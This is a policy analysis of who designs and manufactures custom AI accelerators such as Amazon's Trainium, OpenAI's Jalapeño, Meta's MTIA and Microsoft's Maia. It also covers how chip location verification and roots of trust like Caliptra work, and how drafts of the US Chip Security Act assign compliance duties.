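Access to TSMC's factories may be another motive, though the evidence is thinner. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip business, has said that its plan to sell chips depends on how much capacity TSMC can provide, according to World Journal's *亞馬遜要賣自研AI晶片 面臨三考驗*. Design houses also lobby for capacity. Alchip's chief executive, Johnny Shen, told the Taipei Times (2024) that his company had asked TSMC for advanced packaging capacity on behalf of "a specific customer". If Amazon and Alchip both place orders, Amazon has two ways to ask for capacity. But TSMC knows where the chips are going and might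 not give the two companies more than it would give Amazon alone.

Amazon added another partner in September 2026, when Qualcomm agreed to supply several generations of custom silicon and optical networking for its data centres. Press accounts of the terms conflict. ITPro's *Qualcomm and Amazon team up on AI chip development, optical networking* reports that Qualcomm is issuing warrants for 25 million shares "in Amazon", while Asianet Newsable's *MRVL Stock Keeps Climbing As CEO Shrugs Off Qualcomm-Amazon Threat* reports that Amazon has the right to buy up to $4 billion of Qualcomm stock. The second version is almost certainly correct, because a company issues warrants on its own shares. Some of the warrants depend on Amazon buying up to $60 billion of Qualcomm's products. Google's deal with Marvell also rewards orders with shares.

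Neither outlet connects Qualcomm with Trainium. Asianet Newsable describes the chips as custom silicon for AI inference and networking, so they could be a separate family, parts used alongside Trainium, or some of each. Amazon also remains a Marvell customer. Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, responded to the Qualcomm deal by calling his company "the Switzerland of this entire market" because it works with everybody. That fairly describes Marvell's customer list, but Marvell also sells networking chips and optical parts, so it does not necessarily help design every customer's AI accelerator.

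### Trainium4 and sales to outsiders

Patel and colleagues expected Trainium4, the next generation, to come in two versions with different links between chips. One would use UALink, an open industry standard, and the other Nvidia's NVLink. Several design houses would take part, with Alchip leading the back-end work on both. HeadTopics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* reports that Amazon confirmed the two types of link in December 2026, but Alchip's role is still only an analyst's claim.

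In the NVLink version of Amazon's chip, Nvidia would supply part of the package, much as Synopsys supplies part of the Trainium3 die. Patel and colleagues say this part, a "fusion chiplet", needs extra integration and testing, and they expected the work to wait while Nvidia's engineers finished Nvidia's own products. Nvidia would be better placed than Amazon to change anything inside the chiplet.

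HeadTopics dates Trainium4 to the second half of 2027, while World Journal puts it within a few months of December 2026. The later date seems more reliable because it comes from coverage of Amazon's own announcement. Alchip expected to tape out a 2-nanometre accelerator by the end of 2026. It did not name the customer, and Amazon is not its only one, but the timing would suit a chip due in late 2027. If the accelerator is Trainium4, adding circuits to comply with a law passed in 2027 would require new masks.

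Amazon has so far rented Trainium out through its cloud service, AWS, and kept the hardware in its own buildings. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that chief executive Andy Jassy told investors Amazon would sell Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027. DIGITIMES's *誰與Google、聯發科爭鋒ASIC？* (2026) adds that Amazon will sell complete racks, as Google does, rather than single processors.

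The same plan has made Annapurna more separate from the rest of Amazon. In December 2025 Amazon put it into a new organisation under DeSantis, who reports to Jassy rather than to the head of AWS. Xie and colleagues write that this organisation has its own profit-and-loss account. One part of Amazon now designs the chips and another operates them, and from 2027 some buyers will have no cloud contract and will not use AWS data centres. A duty on "Amazon" would cover both parts, but a duty on the legal entity that designed the chips might cover only Annapurna. Annapurna has the engineers to add a feature but may have no access to a rack once a customer owns it.

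### OpenAI's chip with Broadcom

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, runs trained language models. In their joint announcement, OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) credit OpenAI with designing it "from scratch" and Broadcom with networking and silicon implementation, which usually means back-end design. The Canadian manufacturer Celestica provides boards and racks. But OpenAI and Broadcom also call the chip "co-developed" in the announcement, and Broadcom's Hock Tan refers to "co-developing our industry-leading silicon directly with OpenAI", so it is unclear whether the chip had one designer or two.

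*OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*, a Reuters report republished by TechCentral, says that TSMC makes the chip and that SK Hynix and Samsung supply Broadcom with memory. In the report, Tan complained that memory costs were hurting Broadcom's margin on custom chips. They would not if Broadcom sold only engineering hours, so it evidently buys the parts and sells a finished product. Jalapeño therefore looks like turnkey supply, though neither company has said outright in these statements who pays TSMC.

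OpenAI and Broadcom put the time from initial design to tape-out at nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring and date the start of design work to the middle of 2024. Both figures can be true if the companies counted only from when the architecture was fairly settled. Deployment was due by the end of 2026, about two and a half years after that start, compared with the usual three or four years for such chips. With a short schedule, new circuits required by a mandate could reach the market sooner, but regulators would have much less time to influence a given chip.

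OpenAI may not operate the chips itself. Reuters reports that only OpenAI will use them, but Tan expects to deploy them in data centres "with Microsoft and other partners". Outside companies will similarly house Anthropic's TPUs.

### Meta and Microsoft

Meta's engineers have described the first two generations of MTIA in papers at the computer-architecture conference ISCA, in 2023 and 2025, so there is little doubt that Meta sets the architecture, which it built around its own recommendation systems. Broadcom is the partner usually named for the rest of the work. Reuters reports that Meta, Amazon and Google have turned to "the likes of Broadcom and Marvell" for design services and for circuit blocks that are hard to develop in-house. This supports the idea that MTIA contains outside engineering, but Reuters does not say which supplier works for which customer, and "design services" could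 mean anything from a few interface blocks to the complete layout. Qualcomm has also named Meta as a data-centre customer, with production expected in 2028, but ITPro does not link that deal to MTIA.

Microsoft also presents Maia as its own design, and TSMC makes it. Press and analyst reports have linked both Global Unichip and Marvell to the back-end work, possibly on different generations. Murphy's remark that Marvell serves every large US cloud company is consistent with these reports, but he was talking about all of Marvell's business. The division of work is therefore less certain for Maia than for the other three companies' chips.

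### From layout to turnkey supply

The table is ordered by how much each partner does, from least to most. MTIA and Maia are at the bottom because the evidence is too vague to rank them.

| Chip | The partner's work | Who buys from TSMC | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3, Amazon's masks | Alchip: layout and package | Amazon | One analyst firm is the source for the split |
| Trainium3, Alchip's masks | Alchip: layout, package and purchasing | Alchip | The share of total volume |
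| Trainium2 | Marvell: layout and package, perhaps some logic, with help from Alchip | Unclear | What "designed" means in Marvell's case |
| Jalapeño | Broadcom: implementation, networking and memory purchases | Probably Broadcom | "Designed" by OpenAI or "co-developed" |
| MTIA | Broadcom: design services and circuit blocks | Unclear | How much of the layout is Broadcom's |
| Maia | Global Unichip or Marvell: back-end work | Unclear | Which partner worked on which generation |

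Trainium2 could rank lower or higher, depending on whether Marvell bought the wafers. None of these arrangements goes as far as Broadcom's sale of complete TPU racks to Anthropic. Celestica builds the racks for Jalapeño.

For every chip in the table, the back-end partner does more than layout. Alchip's work on Amazon's own masks comes closest to layout alone, but Alchip also designs the package, which is where a tamper-resistant enclosure would have to go. Back-end partners on chips of this size no longer just turn finished logic into a physical layout, because the package has become one of the hardest parts to get right.

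### Alchip and Global Unichip

Unlike Broadcom and Marvell, which are large US companies with many products of their own, the two Taiwanese design houses are easy to overlook in a debate about American chips.

Alchip is based in Taipei. Veterans of the chip industry in Silicon Valley and Japan founded it in 2003, according to TSMC's supplier profile *Alchip Technologies*. It sells no chips under its own name. Shen presents this as an advantage over MediaTek and Qualcomm, which compete with some of the companies they design for. A law that defined a chip's designer as the company whose brand is on it would not cover Alchip.

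Alchip's income comes from turnkey supply and from non-recurring engineering (NRE), a one-off fee for designing and testing a new chip. The balance between the two varies a great deal. NRE was between 30% and 40% of sales in the third quarter of 2025 and over 50% in the fourth. Its share rose because Alchip had lost a generation of Amazon's production orders, which reduced total sales.

Alchip's gross margin, the part of revenue left after direct costs, rose from 21% in the second quarter of 2025 to 28% in the third and 42% in the fourth. Quartr attributes the fourth-quarter level to the high share of NRE. Turnkey supply brings in large sums, but Alchip keeps little of the money because most of it goes to TSMC and other suppliers. Such a company might find it hard to absorb the cost of a new legal duty and would try to pass it on to the customer.

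Alchip earned 78% of its revenue from North America in 2025, according to its results. The company has moved away from China, where its customers once included the chip designer Phytium, and China's share of revenue had fallen to 10% by 2024. It still has some business there, including an automotive chip that went into mass production in 2025. Alchip's dependence on American customers gives the US government leverage over it even though it is a foreign company.

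Global Unichip, based in Hsinchu, also earns design fees and turnkey revenue, and the turnkey revenue is usually larger. It seldom names its customers, so reports of its connection with Microsoft come from outside the company.

Global Unichip stands out because TSMC, a foundry, is its largest shareholder, with about 35%. TSMC accounts for the company as an associate, not a subsidiary, which means TSMC has influence but not control. Still, a designer-based mandate is based on the assumption that designers and foundries are separate groups of companies. If Global Unichip were the designer of record for a Maia chip, the foundry would own about a third of the company that had to comply.

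## What engineering documents and tests show about who controls each feature

To add a location check to a custom chip, a company must control the right piece of hardware or software. Contracts show who gets paid for the chip, but the simplest way to find out who controls that piece is to follow one check from start to finish.

Suppose a regulator wants to check whether an accelerator is still in Malaysia. A landmark server (a trusted computer at a known address) in Singapore sends the chip a challenge. Firmware on the chip passes the challenge to the root of trust, which signs it with a secret key unique to that chip. The server checks the signature and times the reply. Someone in the Malaysian data centre has to keep the machine running and connected.

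The check therefore depends on a key, a root of trust, firmware, landmark servers and an operator. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) is unusually specific about who should provide them. It proposes that "chip manufacturers" such as Nvidia or AMD give every chip a key, store it securely, update the firmware and set up the servers. Exporters or end users would start a check whenever the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, asked for one.

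This is a sensible plan for a GPU. For a TPU, "chip manufacturer" could mean Google, Broadcom or TSMC, and it isn't obvious that any one of them could do all four jobs.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to location verification. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware work at under $1 million and the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which a hyperscaler could afford for a single family of chips. Their figures come from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 proposal that later papers on the method build on.

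### What the reply time shows

In optical fibre, each millisecond of the round trip allows the chip to be about 100 kilometres from the server.

Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore and Shenzhen about 2,600. If the server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, because a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds.

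Real replies are slower than this because cables take detours, routers queue packets and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If congestion delayed the reply from Kuala Lumpur to 30 milliseconds, the bound would be 3,000 kilometres, still correct but too loose to rule out Shenzhen. The usual remedies are to repeat the measurement and keep the fastest reply, and to put servers close to the chips.

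If a regulator subtracts the time the chip spends on its signature, a cheat who computes the signature faster could gain 100 kilometres for every millisecond saved. A signing circuit that takes a short, predictable time would reduce this problem, but someone has to include it in the design.

Sources disagree on whether a cheat can make a chip look nearer than it is. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by GeoComply, which sells location checks, and a campaign group that supports the bill, calls this physically impossible. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a cheat could shorten reply times with private fibre and fast links. I think both claims are correct, but they apply to different calculations.

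The strict bound, based on the speed of light, is safe. A regulator who assumes typical internet speeds to get a smaller circle on the map can be fooled by a faster connection. Even if the regulator assumes the speed of signals in fibre, a cheat could use faster radio links to appear slightly closer than they are.

The servers' results also have to be trustworthy. GeoComply suggests that the servers regularly time one another, which would expose a server that is not where it should be but would not stop the company that runs them from altering the results. Nvidia would usually be checking its customers' GPUs, while Google would be checking itself if it ran the servers for TPUs in its own buildings.

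An outside body could run the servers instead, without help from the chip's designers. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites research indicating that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide, and suggests renting them from cloud providers. This is a little awkward for custom chips, because the largest cloud providers are the companies under inspection.

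### Who builds the root of trust

The most detailed public account of the parts on the chip comes from Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project, and the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, publishes the code and documents. Caliptra gives a chip an identity and signed evidence of the firmware it is running. A location check could build on both, but Caliptra does not include one.

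The documents distinguish three roles. The integrator builds the block into a chip, the vendor issues the chip's identity and signs firmware, and the owner controls the machine and adds a second signature. Nvidia would be both integrator and vendor for its own GPUs. On a custom chip, the hyperscaler and its design partner could divide these roles in several ways.

CHIPS Alliance intends companies to adopt its RTL and firmware without modification, according to its *Caliptra* specification, so the integrator has little to design. The integrator still has to connect the root of trust to the rest of the chip. This includes setting which other circuits can send it commands, and some of these settings become permanent at integration, according to the CHIPS Alliance integration documents.

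The integrator also supplies the first code that runs on a small control processor beside Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes this code as specific to each integrator. The code is stored in read-only memory, so changing it later would normally require new masks.

All of this is front-end work for whoever writes the RTL around the block. For Trainium3, that would be Amazon's Annapurna, if SemiAnalysis is right about how the work is divided.

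The CHIPS Alliance explicitly leaves back-end integration out of the specification. A layout partner still has security work to do, such as placing the fuses that hold each chip's secret and shielding them from inspection. It may also handle secrets, because the key that unscrambles the stored secret is part of the hardware and the token that unlocks a new chip for its first tests is a constant in the netlist. An engineer with the complete netlist could presumably read both, though that alone would not reveal any particular chip's identity key.

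### Who writes the key

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes provisioning from a factory tester's point of view. A company can use Caliptra without following the guide's advice.

The tester first unlocks the blank chip, checks that it works and writes tokens that control later access. The chip then enters a manufacturing state, in which the tester writes fingerprints of the public keys that will verify firmware and starts the procedure that puts a unique secret into the fuses.

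The chip derives a pair of keys from that secret and produces a request for an identity certificate. The tester forwards the request to a hardware security module, a guarded appliance that holds the vendor's signing key. The appliance checks the request and signs the certificate. Finally, the tester irreversibly moves the chip into its production state.

The secret can come from a random number generator on the chip, an outside appliance, or a combination of the two. If the appliance supplies the whole secret, whoever controls the appliance could keep a copy and later impersonate the chip. The test house has less opportunity to learn a secret that the chip generates.

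Under the provisioning rules in Open Se Cura, an open-source project hosted by Google, neither the foundry nor the outside packaging and test company is trusted with device secrets or the keys that sign certificates. One company can therefore own the signing appliance while another runs the test machine.

Under turnkey supply, Broadcom or Alchip would normally commission the test, but the customer could still own the appliance that signs the identities. The supplier and the customer would then share provisioning. Trainium3 has two sets of masks, so it might have two arrangements. Public records do not show who holds the signing keys for TPU, Trainium or MTIA.

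### Who signs the firmware

Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the owner. If the chip holds a fingerprint of the owner's key in its fuses, it will not start firmware without that owner's signature. The newer version also checks a signed list of the chip's other firmware, which would probably include the code for a location check.

"Owner" here means the company that controls the machine, which need not be the one with legal title. For a TPU in its own data centre, Google could hold both signing keys and install a location check by itself. The owner is harder to identify for the racks that Broadcom supplies to Anthropic, because the finance company that buys them in the October deal has legal title but no obvious reason to hold a firmware key.

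In Caliptra's reference plan for the fuses, the tester writes the fingerprint of the owner's key during manufacture, which is convenient when the customer is known in advance, as with most custom chips. But if a TPU carried only Google's key and Broadcom later sold it to Anthropic, a firmware update might still need Google's signature. Open Se Cura allows for a change of ownership by letting the new owner set up its identity after the transfer. There is no public information on which approach, if either, the TPU follows.

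Once a chip is in use, its owner can write extra random data into reserved fuses to create a new local identity, and can use other fuses to withdraw old signing keys or block old firmware. The CHIPS Alliance wants the platform owner to be able to configure the root of trust and authorise changes in the chip's life cycle. None of this lets the owner replace the permanent identity that the vendor certified.

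A regulator would want to rely on that permanent identity, but Caliptra's engineers tried to reduce reliance on it. They were protecting an honest owner from someone who had stolen the chip's secret before delivery, whereas in a smuggling case the owner is the suspect. The specification's threat model also excludes attacks that open the chip's package, although it lists some defences against them. Caliptra is therefore good evidence that a standard root of trust can identify a chip, but much weaker evidence that it can withstand attacks by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

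### What the hyperscalers have disclosed

It is uncertain whether any of the custom chips discussed here contains Caliptra. The first version came out in March 2024 and the second in July 2025, according to CHIPS Alliance (2024). Amazon made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025, so its design was almost certainly too far along to use the second version. Future chips are more likely to contain Caliptra. Antmicro's *Caliptra* lists Marvell among the companies in the project's community, so at least one large design partner has some experience with it.

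Google, Amazon and Meta have published more about the security of their servers than about the security of the accelerators inside them. Google has described Titan, its own security chip, which checks a server's firmware at start-up. Amazon has described similar hardware in its Nitro system, on which its Trainium servers run. Meta's papers on MTIA, its AI accelerator, are mostly about design and performance.

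Google came closest to describing remote checks on TPU systems in November 2025, when it announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs on TPUs in a sealed environment. A user's device can verify this environment before sending data, but the signed evidence for that check might come from the host processor rather than the TPU. A regulator could use evidence from the host to identify a server, but would need a key in each accelerator to be sure that nobody had removed the chips and shipped them elsewhere.

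A separate secure processor on the board could fill part of that gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. New AI chips with better security would take at least two years to develop. Google and Amazon already put security chips on their boards, so they might be able to add the secure processor without a design partner. Someone would still have to make it hard to separate the processor from the accelerator.

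### Trials of location and identity

The published trials used Nvidia GPUs. The most informative one on location is in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a preprint by two researchers in Turkey. They rented machines from cloud providers and used public measurement servers to test the claimed locations.

In a first test, on a machine said to be in Sofia, 30 servers returned reply times. The tightest limit from these times placed the machine within 3,168 kilometres of a server. Of 11 false locations tried next, the measurements ruled out nine, each by more than 3,000 kilometres, but did not rule out Reykjavik. A check this coarse might distinguish Europe from East Asia, but not Malaysia from Thailand.

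The researchers got much better results when many servers measured the machine from outside. For a machine with an Nvidia B200, 169 probes replied, and they discarded one whose reading was physically impossible. The nearest probe had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 kilometres of that probe. Together, the remaining 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations.

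167 probes placed a machine with an older V100 within 270 kilometres of its declared site. The nearest useful probe was farther away, with a bound of 298 kilometres. The accuracy depended on where the probes were and had little to do with the GPU's age.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than enforcement would be. The hosts were not trying to cheat, and the false locations were on other continents, which made them easy to reject. The probes timed replies from the host computer's network port, not from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay identified the GPU separately, from small differences in how long its parts took to reach memory, and recorded both results in one certificate. This is weaker evidence of the GPU's location than timing a reply that only the GPU could produce.

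Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by physical variations left over from manufacture, because an owner might extract the chip's key. In their program, many parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly from one chip to the next. A server chooses a new starting number each time so the owner cannot replay an old answer.

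The fingerprinting program ran 480 times on 24 rented H200s, ten times on each GPU with each of two starting numbers. It identified the correct GPU in 98.8% of tests, with a 95% interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Taking the better match from two runs gave the right answer every time, though the lower end of the interval was 98.5%. The sample of 24 GPUs is tiny compared with a data centre, and the tests did not cover transport or large changes in temperature, which might alter the fingerprints.

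They also did not measure location, and combining their method with a location check would be difficult. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of 1%, or 29 milliseconds, could move the distance bound by 2,900 kilometres. The method would need a much faster program or extremely consistent timing before it could replace a key in a delay check.

Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has built a rudimentary prototype of a delay check for the H100, but they give no measurements. The prototype is some evidence that an existing chip can answer a timed query, though it doesn't show how accurate or secure the result would be.

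### Fleet Intelligence in use

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software comes closest to a large deployment of location tracking. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet location services, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report.

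The customer installs a program that collects data on the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The program cannot switch a GPU off or change how it works. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted at the time that it would do much to stop smuggling, since a smuggler could decline to install it.

Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026. It works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but its cryptographic check of the components covers only the last two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Hopper, the evidence that a report comes from a particular genuine chip is presumably weaker.

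In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the software if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing) outside the United States.

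The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. This is a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. Nvidia has not said how often the software gets a location wrong or whether it has caught a diverted chip. The company also plans physical inspections, which suggests that it does not consider the software sufficient.

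The deployment has still weakened the objection that mandates may be infeasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) recounts that in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, but he has nothing in writing, and he has an interest in the answer because he sponsors the Chip Security Act. Nvidia's decision to require the software is better evidence. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reports that the company presents the software as a tool for US government audits.

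The objection is stronger for custom chips. Nvidia could introduce Fleet Intelligence quickly because it designs the GPU, writes its firmware, certifies its identity, runs the servers and has commercial power over the buyers. Broadcom has commercial power over Anthropic through the lease on its racks, but Google probably controls much of the TPU's software. Broadcom and Google would need to cooperate to introduce an equivalent.

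### What would carry over to a custom chip

No one seems to have published a trial of a delay check on a TPU, Trainium, MTIA or Maia. The network half of the method should carry over almost unchanged, because signals travel through a cable at the same speed whatever chip is at the end of it. Researchers could repeat the probe measurements of Alpay and Alpay on a rented TPU machine with a reachable network port to learn where the host computer was.

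Tying that location to a particular accelerator is harder. The fingerprint programs run on Nvidia's software and rely on a race among the many similar processing units in a GPU. A TPU has a few large units that follow a schedule set largely in advance, so it might not produce the same kind of race. Researchers would have to look for other variations and repeat the tests.

A signed reply would work on a custom chip if the chip has a key and a protected way to use it. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer who works on chip governance at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that Nvidia would need only a firmware update because its chips already have the necessary hardware. He does not make that claim for custom chips. If a custom chip lacks a unique key, its operator might be able to write one into spare fuses later, but the company under inspection would then control key provisioning.

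The hyperscalers know whether their chips have such keys and could say so without revealing much about the design. The answer also matters for the Chip Security Act, because the bill does not allow hardware changes to be required.

### Which companies each feature needs

The table lists the companies whose work is essential for each feature if the chip's suppliers divide the work roughly as in Caliptra.

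| Feature | Whose work it needs | Possible on chips already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay check on a chip with a root of trust and key | Firmware signers, server operator and data-centre operator | Yes |
| New root of trust | Front-end designer, then layout partner and test house | No |
| Unique key in an existing root of trust | Test house and the holder of the certificate-signing key | Only in part |
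| Fingerprint in place of a key | Software author, and whoever can register the chips before delivery | Only with a less reliable registration |
| Licence limit enforced by new logic | Front-end designer, then the licence issuer | No |
| Bandwidth cap built into the links | Designer of the input and output circuits | No |
| Tamper-resistant enclosure | Package designer and assembler | Mostly no |
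| Secure processor beside the chip | Board designer and firmware author | Possibly |
| Monitoring software like Fleet Intelligence | Software author and data-centre operator | Yes |

A new root of trust and most limits on use can't be built without the front-end designer. That designer has little influence over the key, though, unless it also controls provisioning.

If a chip already has a root of trust and key, a delay check depends on the companies that sign its firmware and on an operator who keeps it reachable. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method cannot track chips during shipping or storage, when they are switched off. A chip that does not respond might be in a crate, under repair or in another country, and the company that runs the data centre is best placed to explain which.

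## What the text of the Chip Security Act says about who is bound

Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act in early December 2026 but had not yet published the final wording. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law with this one. Passage isn't certain, though, because Nvidia's lobbying got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's bill.

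The latest official version of the Act is an amendment to the House defence bill offered by Representative Bill Huizenga, the Act's sponsor (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 28 June 2026). It has not been enacted, and the final text may differ. Eastland's anonymous sources described the changes to the Act as minimal, but Eastland does not specify which version the negotiators started from. Even a small change could affect who must comply, because that depends largely on single words such as "designs" and "party".

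Accounts of the Chip Security Act differ on who would have to comply. FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorses the bill, writes "advanced chip manufacturers" in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026). The Reuters journalists Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen write "chipmakers" in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, writes "exporters" in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

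These descriptions differ little for an Nvidia GPU, but for Amazon's Trainium3 they could refer to three different companies. TSMC manufactures the chip, Amazon would call itself the chipmaker, and the exporter is whoever ships it abroad. Huizenga's June amendment doesn't assign the main duty to any of them.

### From "outfitted" to "secured"

The first version, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* of May 2025, would have required a chip to be "outfitted with" location verification before it went abroad. Whoever held the legal duty, the companies that build chips would have had to put that capability into the chip or its firmware.

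By July the drafters had prepared a replacement for the whole bill, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), which changes "outfitted with" to "secured by" and adds a list of acceptable mechanisms, including on-site audits and certifications by the company that controls the chips. An auditor who counts the chips in a data centre can help to secure them in this sense without touching their circuits, so a company with no part in the design could now comply.

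The July draft and an August discussion draft, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), required some form of location verification. That requirement had changed by March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version by 42 votes to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the new version's main clause, which requires the mechanism to show whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern".

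Checking whether a chip is in a destination of concern is easier than locating the chip. In the June amendment, a destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. A mechanism would not need to distinguish Malaysia from Thailand unless Commerce added one of them. Even a coarse delay check might be enough if it could rule out China.

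The table compares the versions. "Transfer" means a transfer within a foreign country.

| | May 2025 bill | July and August 2025 drafts | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Export, re-export or transfer | The same | The same | The same, with an express exclusion for chips in the United States |
| Who carries the duty | No named holder for the mechanism; licence holders must report diversion | The same, with an exemption for fabricators that do not design the chip | No named holder in the main clause; exporters, as CBO reads it | No named holder; Commerce must seek comment on who is covered; fabricator exemption |
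| Mechanisms that count | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures that implement location verification | Audits, company certifications, server pings and other measures | Audits, attestations, location trackers and other measures | Audits, attestations, server pings and other measures |
| Hardware changes | No limit on what Commerce may require | No instruction to require "hardware-based" location checks | Not discussed by CBO or Rehman | No instruction to require location checks that need "physical changes to hardware" |

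Rehman and CBO do not mention a fabricator exemption in the March text, but the text probably had one, since the earlier drafts and the later amendment both contain one.

The drafters also dropped two studies of more ambitious features. The May 2025 bill required Commerce to study ways to verify a chip's workload and to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips, but neither study is in the August draft or the June amendment. Most limits on use would need the front-end designer's involvement, so dropping the studies made the designer less important to the Act.

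### A duty with no named holder

Under the main clause of the June amendment, Commerce "shall require any covered integrated circuit product" that goes abroad to have a chip security mechanism. The requirement applies to the product, but a violation would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most US export controls. Commerce can only penalise a person or company, so someone will have to decide which one.

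Huizenga's bill mostly leaves the Commerce Department to decide who is bound. Commerce must report to Congress within 210 days of enactment on the mechanisms it plans to propose, publish draft regulations within 270 days, and issue a final rule within one year. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the draft regulations would be due in September 2027 and the final rule by that December. Companies would have about three months between those deadlines to see whether Commerce thought they were covered and to object.

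With the draft regulations, Commerce must ask the public about possible guidance on "the categories of persons subject to this requirement". The amendment's main clause does not say who must comply, and this is the closest the amendment comes to addressing that gap. Commerce has no clear obligation to list those categories after asking. It could publish a rule that repeats the language about products and leave the companies to settle in their contracts who must comply.

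Commerce may also require mechanisms that vary "by geographical region and by party". The amendment does not define "party", which could mean the seller, the designer or the company that runs the chips. On a broad reading, Commerce could ask a hyperscaler for attestations and a little-known reseller for server pings, even if both held the same chip.

The exporter is the most natural candidate for the main duty, because export, re-export and transfer all happen when a chip moves or changes hands. Under the 2018 law, a re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country. If Anthropic defaulted on a lease for TPUs in Malaysia and someone else there took over the racks, that would be an in-country transfer.

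Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, and CBO reads the March text as making a chip security mechanism one more condition for obtaining or keeping it. CBO also expects Commerce to refuse more licences as a result. This reading fits the trigger well, and Commerce would not have to investigate who wrote a chip's RTL. But the exporter may not be able to supply the mechanism. If a finance company exported a TPU rack, it would have to get a firmware-based location check from whoever signs the TPU's firmware, and a contract made years earlier might not oblige the signer to help.

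Commerce could instead place the duty on the designer, as the fabricator exemption seems to imply. It could also bind both the designer and the exporter, making the designer responsible for the capability and the exporter for using it. The plural "categories of persons" allows this.

Whatever Commerce chooses, the mechanism requirement doesn't cover chips in the United States. If TSMC ships a Trainium3 from Taiwan to an Amazon data centre in Virginia, the Act doesn't require anyone to give it a security mechanism while it stays there. Much of Anthropic's new TPU capacity is due to be in the United States, so even these very large leases might involve few covered chips. The duty would begin when someone sent a chip abroad, perhaps years later on the second-hand market, when it would be too late to add a circuit.

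### Whether custom chips are covered

The 2025 drafts limited the requirement to products "marketed" for AI data centres, which could have exempted custom chips altogether. A company that builds an accelerator only for its own use does not market it to anyone, so Google or Amazon could have argued that their chips were outside the Act, at least before they began to sell hardware.

The June amendment uses the phrase "designed or marketed", which closes most of this gap because a TPU is designed for a data centre, whoever buys it. The amendment covers products under the US export-control classifications for advanced AI chips and computers, mainly 3A090 and 4A090, and items that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar".

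One exclusion is ambiguous. It covers microprocessors such as CPUs, unless they are "graphics processing units or similar products". A lawyer might argue that a TPU is excluded because it is a processor but not a GPU. The better reading is that an AI accelerator is a similar product, since it does the same work in the same data centers, and that the drafters wanted to exclude ordinary server processors. The Commerce Department could resolve the ambiguity with a one-sentence clarification.

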